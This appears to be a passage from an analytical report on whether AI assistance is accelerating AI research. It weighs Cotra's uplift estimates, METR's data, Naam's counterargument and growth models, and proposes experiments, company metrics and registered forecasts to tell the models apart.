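If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, because their labour is only one of several inputs. Cotra uses three steps to infer this speedup from the pace of progress.

1. Overall capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency, and researchers improve only the software. If software supplied two thirds of the old pace and training compute grows as before, software must now improve (2 − ⅓)/⅔ = 2.5 times as fast. If it supplied half, the factor is 3. Cotra uses 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it.
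2. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Labour must then rise by the square of 2 to 3, which gives an uplift of 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the uplift has to be larger still to maintain it, and Cotra puts it at about 10.

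The first step seems sound if METR is right about training compute, but its result depends heavily on which estimate of the acceleration one uses. The second step depends even more on the exponent for labour, and Redwood Research considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible. The next table repeats the first two steps with different inputs, but keeps software's share of the old pace at two thirds.

| Acceleration of AI progress caused by AI | Software pace | Uplift, exponent 0.7 | Uplift, exponent 0.5 | Uplift, exponent 0.3 |
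|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.45 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 14 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 21 |
| 3 | 4 | 7.2 | 16 | above 30 |

Uplifts of 2 and 20 are both compatible with METR's uncertainty. The Cobb-Douglas form is also an assumption. If labour replaces compute less easily than this form assumes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 and equal weights, a 2.5-fold software pace requires an uplift of about 11 instead of 6.3. With an elasticity of 0.5, no uplift is large enough to reach that pace, because research effort can't rise above twice its starting level without more experiments.

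Cotra gives no formula for the third step, but Jones's law supplies one. At the old pace, growth in staff and experiment compute just made up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If software progresses s times as fast and those inputs keep growing as before, AI has to make up for the extra difficulty:

growth rate of uplift = (s − 1) × g ÷ (r × labour's share)

Here g is the old growth rate of software efficiency, about 1.1 a year. With s = 2.5 and a labour share of one half, the uplift must double every 3.3 months to hold the pace steady if r = 1.3, or every 4.8 months if r = 1.9. Starting from 6.3, it would have to reach 10 after two to three months and between 35 and 80 after a year.

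Cotra's figure of 10 therefore fits best if AI became the main cause of the acceleration only recently. That agrees with METR's view that other factors played a large role in late 2025. If AI had caused the whole acceleration from the start, the uplift would now have to be far higher than anyone reports, unless ideas get harder to find much more slowly than these values of r imply.

In informal polls on the company's messaging system, Anthropic staff used emoji reactions to estimate how much the most capable internal model sped up their work in October. They put the speed-up at about 12x, close to Cotra's 10x. METR gave the polls little weight because respondents put so little thought into their answers. Redwood Research had raised the same doubt about an earlier Anthropic survey, asking what the question was and how long people spent answering it. If staff overestimate by a factor of 1.5,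 as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did, the true speed-up would be 8x.

The agreement between 10 and 12 is weak evidence for either number. Kwa's estimate, based on code output in the second quarter of 2026, is much lower, at about 2.5. Redwood Research's formula converts this to an overall acceleration of 1.44, close to METR's 1.4 for all developers. Uplift could have risen from 2.5 to 10 by October, but it would have had to double twice in about five months.

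### Superintelligence within a year

Cotra also writes that, if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That would require Anthropic's pace to keep rising. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, Anthropic will gain another 29 AECI points in the next year, equal to two years of progress at the old pace but no more than it gained the year before.

Future progress depends heavily on how much each gain speeds up the next. In the last 12 months, Anthropic made as much progress as it would have made in two years at its old pace. If each gain of that size doubles the pace, the next three take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and the whole infinite series fits into the coming year. If each gain makes the pace only 10% faster, the next takes 10.9 months and the one after it 9.9, so the company completes only one in the coming year. Both paths pass through the same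 pace in October 2026, twice the old one.

Cotra's own third step implies that compounding is harder, because the uplift from AI assistance must double every few months just to maintain the pace of progress. Large further gains in assistance could therefore leave that pace unchanged, and progress would accelerate only if the uplift doubled more quickly.

A rough calculation suggests that even Cotra's tenfold uplift falls well short of making acceleration self-sustaining. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, that requires each ECI point to raise research productivity by at least 15%. If AI gave Anthropic's researchers no uplift in October 2025 and a tenfold uplift a year later, when AECI was 29 points higher, each point raised productivity by about 8%. That is slightly less than the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues had estimated from other data. The figure would be even lower if, as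 is realistic, AI was already providing some uplift in October 2025. However, AECI points may not equal ECI points, and an average over the year would hide any sharp rise in recent months.

### Naam's case and the unreleased models

Six weeks before METR's assessment, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the data showed no runaway acceleration. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects extremely rapid progress compared with almost any other technology. But Naam calculates that, even with research fully automated, the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

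Two observations support this case. AI does worse at real research than on benchmarks. Keeping up the same pace of progress also takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. Naam writes that better data could change the conclusion, and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

METR's data on unreleased models weaken the claim that progress has not accelerated. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Including the unreleased models makes that reading hard to defend and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders see these models late, so public data can miss an acceleration while it is happening.

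The internal models do not completely rule out a jump. When dprkay replotted the graph, a jump at Mythos also fitted well, although the slope after the jump was still 1.63 times the earlier one. Mythos belongs to a family of larger models than its predecessors, so part of the measured acceleration may reflect a single increase in size.

The new data weaken Naam's main argument less than they weaken the observation about missing acceleration. A loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace once, as long as people keep adding staff and chips. At the 8% per point calculated above, the loop would have a little over half the strength that Cunningham and colleagues require, so it would still fall short of the threshold, though by much less than Naam's factor of 5 to 10.

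### What one doubling shows

The acceleration was larger than several informed forecasters had expected. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one. *My picture of the present in AI* had estimated that making engineers 1.6 times as fast would speed up AI progress by only 15% to 20%.

That estimate uses the same reasoning as Cotra's, but in the opposite direction. The forecasters may therefore have understood how uplift turns into progress but misjudged how fast uplift would grow. How far off they were is also uncertain, because the lowest figure METR would find unsurprising, 1.3, is at the top of Greenblatt's range.

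One doubling is still evidence against the claim that AI assistance leaves the pace of progress unchanged. If that claim were true, other causes, such as hiring, experiment compute or the late arrival of reinforcement learning, would have to explain the whole acceleration. They could explain much of the change in late 2025, but METR, which saw the redacted evidence, thinks they probably don't explain why the faster pace has lasted for a year.

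The result is also relevant to the limits set by experiment compute. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the loop into three links and considers each in light of METR's findings.

| Link in the loop | Davidson's view after METR's report |
|---|---|
| Higher capability provides more research labour | much stronger than expected |
| More labour increases total research effort | slightly stronger, but compute may still limit it later |
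| More research effort raises capability | somewhat stronger than expected |

The doubling is evidence against the most extreme version of the compute limit, in which extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. It is not evidence for or against a ceiling at several times today's pace, which Davidson finds more plausible. It also doesn't show what would happen if training runs stopped growing, since some algorithms may help only at larger scale. Davidson now thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than before, but calls it "far from inevitable".

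None of this establishes that r is above 1. Under Jones's law with Cotra's square-root assumption, an uplift of 6.3 makes software progress 2.5 times as fast whether r is 0.5 or 2, and r affects only what happens afterwards. Because a one-time speedup and a compounding loop look alike at first, the evidence has to come from later doublings, with hardware and human labour held fixed or corrected for. Anthropic was adding both throughout the year. If Cotra is right that experiment compute matters as much as labour, r would have to exceed 2, not just 1, for progress to keep accelerating on fixed hardware.

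## Experiments and records that would separate the models

To find out which growth model is right, a company would have to change one input while holding the others fixed, or record every input closely enough to account for its effect. Ho and Whitfill favour experiments because they think researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing data. They propose randomising researchers' compute budgets, isolating the role of data in software gains, and testing how algorithmic improvements carry over from small to large models.

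### Randomised compute and labour

In the first experiment, a company assigns compute budgets to its teams at random. It then measures how much software progress each team makes, for example by how far the team cuts the compute needed to reach a fixed score. Without random assignment, the best teams would probably get the largest budgets, and compute would look more useful than it is.

Cunningham and colleagues would randomise labour too, which would show how well labour can replace compute. They suggest using AI labour because human teams are expensive. A company can also multiply AI labour a hundredfold, which would make the experiment more informative. The table shows research effort relative to an ordinary team, with equal weights on labour and compute.

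| σ | Labour × 4 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 100, compute × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 30 | 36 |

Ordinary differences between teams could hide the effect of σ in a test with four times the labour. With a hundred times the labour, a gain of only about twofold would favour the compute-limited model, while a gain of tenfold or more would count against a low ceiling.

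The same set-up could test the threshold for acceleration without historical data, as long as the AI researchers are copies of one unchanging model. Suppose that doubling the number of copies on the same compute speeds up progress by 41%, and that every team slows by 24% each time it doubles efficiency. Under Jones's law, labour's part of λ is then 0.5 and β is 0.4. Their ratio, which already accounts for fixed experiment compute, is 1.25, above the threshold of 1. But a narrow task may run out of improvements much sooner than AI research as a whole, so a ratio below 1 on one task would be weak evidence against an explosion.

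The cheapest option that Cunningham and colleagues suggest is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If σ is 1, the third answer should equal the product of the first two. If σ is 0.5 and λ is 1, doubling either input alone gives 1.33 times the progress, so the product is 1.78, while doubling both gives 2. Managers' estimates would have to be accurate to within about 10% to reveal that difference.

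Cunningham and colleagues also want a trial that measures the benefit of extra capability, whereas METR's trials compared work with AI to work without it. A company could give a new internal model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks early, while the rest keep the old one. By the threshold of 15% per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a model five points better would have to double research effort for acceleration to sustain itself. Because everyone in such a trial would have AI, developers would have less reason to refuse to take part or withhold tasks.

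### Data and scale

Researchers isolate the role of data by training older and newer model designs on older and newer datasets, then comparing the compute each combination needs to reach the same performance. Patel and Han's comparison, which credited most of the improvement since GPT-2 to data, is an early version of this experiment. Ho and Whitfill say such a result could lower the odds of a software intelligence explosion. The effect depends on whether AI systems can produce the data themselves. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering text for pretraining gives a one-time boost, but that developers may be able to keep expanding the data for later training and automate some of that work.

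A more informative experiment would compare two groups of AI researchers with equal hardware. One group could use only existing human text and whatever AI systems write or check. The other could also buy new work from human experts. If the first group kept up through several doublings of efficiency, the loop could supply its own data. If it fell steadily behind, a shortage of human data could stop the acceleration even with r above 1.

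Scaling studies vary the size of the training run and measure how much compute a new method saves at each size. If small runs reliably predict which methods work best in large ones, AI researchers can make progress with experiments that use little compute, which would count against the compute-limited model. If the best methods stand out only in large runs, the results would favour that model.

A related question is whether software can keep improving when training runs stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which it cannot:

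capability = min(A, T) × T

Here T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 1 to 100 raises capability from 100 to 10,000, and raising A further adds nothing until T grows. Gundlach and colleagues found that past inventions helped most at large scale, which fits this formula. But developers may have found such inventions simply because they were planning larger runs and looked for methods to suit them.

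Past data cannot show whether software progress depends on growing hardware, because training budgets grew throughout. An experiment could have one group improve models with a fixed training budget and another with a budget that grows every few months. If the first group's gains stopped much sooner, that would show that software progress does depend on growing hardware.

Ho and Whitfill concede that testing methods at the frontier requires a frontier-sized training run, which few organisations can afford. Those few could collect some of the evidence at almost no extra cost. Before each large run, researchers would record the score their small experiments predict, then compare it with the actual score.

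### Records companies could keep

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics and rates how feasible and commercially sensitive each one is. Many concern human oversight. The five below would supply inputs for the growth models.

| Metric | Use in the growth models | Feasibility | Sensitivity | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | growth rate of A | moderate to high | low to moderate | larger training runs can also raise efficiency |
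| Number of researchers | human labour | moderate to high | moderate to high | companies may keep hiring until automation is complete |
| Compute by type of use | experiment compute and AI labour | moderate to high | high | companies may classify the same work differently |
| Compute's share of research spending | weight of compute | high | moderate | chip prices and larger training runs also change it |
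| Researchers' time by activity | tasks that still need people | moderate | low to moderate | company priorities may have changed |

Records of efficiency on fixed tasks need to be paired with records of the highest score any model reaches, because the compute needed to score 50% on a test could keep falling while no model gets past 75%. Companies would also need to record efficiency in both training and running models, since running efficiency determines how many AI researchers a chip can support.

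Most of these records show automation only after it has happened. They could also fail to show a turning point. If one human task, such as setting the direction of research, is the bottleneck, automating it could speed up progress dramatically while the metrics barely change.

Compute's share of spending is too coarse a measure for estimating r, because it combines compute for experiments with compute for running AI researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues therefore want companies to report spending separately for people, compute for experiments and compute for AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on compute for AI labour. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1%, but the growth figure does not show how large it is now.

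AI labour's share of research spending affects r. Suppose AI labour grows tenfold in a year, while people and experiments grow at the OpenAI rates used earlier and efficiency triples. If AI labour's share is 1%, r is 0.95. If it is 30%, r is 0.74, because the same gain in efficiency took more research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues break the strength of the loop into three elasticities, whose product must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself.

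| Elasticity | Current estimate | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gained per unit of research effort | about 1 | training compute since 2024, and spending and growth for each input |
| Research effort gained per unit of capability | almost no evidence | trials of newer models against older ones, and spending on AI labour |
| Capability gained per unit of efficiency | 6.5 ECI points per unit of log efficiency | efficiency measured at several scales |

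They suggest a second way to estimate the middle elasticity. Older data imply that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of an AI. Multiplying that percentage by AI labour's share of research spending gives the gain in research effort per point. A gain of 15% would require AI labour to make up between half and all of research spending, while the survey estimate of 9% would require roughly 30% to 60%. If companies reported a much lower share, at least one of the two methods would be wrong. The second method assumes that companies buy the cheapest mix of inputs, and it combines two studies of different tasks and models.

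Breaking down efficiency gains by type of algorithm would help identify a temporary growth spurt. If a system has two essential parts that each use half its compute, and AI can improve only one of them, total efficiency can at most double, so progress would accelerate for a while and then stall.

The 14 metrics do not include the generation times that Ord wants companies to report. A useful log would record when each model's training started, when staff first used the model for research, and when its successor reached the same stage, with separate entries for pretraining and post-training. The log should also record the gain from each cycle, because shortening post-training cycles from weeks to days would not speed up progress if the gain per cycle shrank by the same proportion.

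Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to require standardised reports, because current rules either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify which indicators to report. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took up the subject on 30 November 2026 in its *Technical primer*, which discusses what evidence would help governments and the public keep track of automated AI research. The primer warns that faster progress could outpace the ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. To guard against this, early warning matters more than the exact shape of the growth curve.

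Some voluntary reporting has begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators monitor these figures from inside the company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what values of its metrics would trigger limits.

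### Predictions that could fail

The clearest test would be a separate research programme in which AI systems do all the work on fixed hardware and each improved model replaces the last. The table gives predictions for two years, assuming efficiency takes six months to double the first time. λ − β is 0.2 in the hyperbolic case and −0.2 in the fading case. In the compute-limited case, β is 0.5 and research effort has already reached its ceiling.

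| Hypothesis | Prediction for the next two years | Observation that would count against it | Excuse to rule out in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | A rises 16-fold, and every doubling takes about six months | A rises less than 13-fold or more than 25-fold | "Extra chips or human help changed the pace." Fix both, or log every change. |
| Hyperbolic until A has risen 32-fold | A rises 38-fold, and the fifth doubling takes 3.4 months | A rises less than 25-fold | "Software was already near its limit." State the range over which r should stay above 1. |
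| Fading | A rises 10-fold, and the third doubling takes about eight months | A rises more than 13-fold | "An outside discovery caused the speed-up." Bar outside ideas, or log them. |
| Compute-limited | A rises 7-fold, and extra AI labour barely helps | a hundredfold increase in AI labour multiplies the pace several times over | "The ceiling is higher than expected" or "experiments got cheaper." State the ceiling and how to count experiments. |

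If each measurement of A may be wrong by a factor of 1.5, two years is just long enough to distinguish hyperbolic from exponential growth, but too short to distinguish exponential from fading growth. Fading and compute-limited growth also look similar, so the test needs a second programme with twice the compute, which would progress almost twice as fast if compute were the limit.

Current AI systems may not be good enough for a broad version of this test. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Researchers could start with tasks that AI can already do alone, such as improving a clearly defined score, but acceleration on those tasks might not extend to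 research that needs new ideas.

Companies could also apply the table to their ordinary records after correcting for growth in chips, staff and the share of automated work, though each correction adds uncertainty. Staggering when teams get new chips and new AI tools would help separate their effects.

Confidentiality is a harder problem. Estimating r requires growth rates and spending shares but not absolute amounts, so companies could publish figures relative to a base year. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into industry totals. These totals would protect individual companies but hide the differences between them that help separate the effects of compute and labour. Independent checks would also matter, because a company might understate automation to avoid regulation. Even full access may leave disagreements. METR says that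 much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

Benchmarks stop measuring progress once models reach the top of them, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Evaluators can extend a series of results by running old and new tests on the same models while the old tests are still useful. Owen and Bye's method has no fixed maximum, since an AI could beat the human invention, but it needs a new paper whenever models have learned about the old one in training.

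### Registering forecasts

Even perfect data would not refute a model whose supporters can adjust r, σ or the software ceiling after seeing the results. A forecast registered in advance prevents this by fixing the data series, the corrections for other inputs, the range of each parameter, the deadline and the result that would count as failure. It should also fix the method of analysis, because the choice of method strongly affected METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration.

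Some forecasts with target dates already exist. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 METR study in which experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, while people with strong forecasting records gave 8%. In May 2026 Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could autonomously build its own successor. Scoring Clark's forecast fairly would require defining a test of that ability beforehand.

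Testing a single yes-or-no forecast reveals little about which model is right. If growth in effective compute triples, the result favours the experts over the other group by 2.5 to 1; if it doesn't, it favours the other group by only 1.15 to 1. Forecasts of successive doubling times are more informative. Suppose one forecaster expects the fourth doubling to take 4 months and another expects 6, each with an uncertainty of about 20%. If it takes 4 months, the result favours the first forecaster by about 8 to 1, and later doublings can add to the evidence.

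Forecasters could also register the reasons behind their numbers. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a Georgetown University report on a July 2025 expert workshop, sets out the assumptions behind experts' disagreements about automated AI research. A forecaster who expects compute to limit progress could predict both the slowdown and the result of the randomised compute experiment. If they were right about the slowdown but wrong about the experiment, that would suggest that something other than compute caused the slowdown.

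Company staff can make better-informed forecasts than outsiders, but publishing them might reveal secrets. Staff could instead leave sealed forecasts with an auditor, who would open them on a set date. Every forecast should state whether it still applies if developers deliberately slow down. Otherwise, if the predicted acceleration doesn't happen, the forecaster could blame the slowdown. Anthropic expects its own metrics to shift if companies coordinate on the pace of development.
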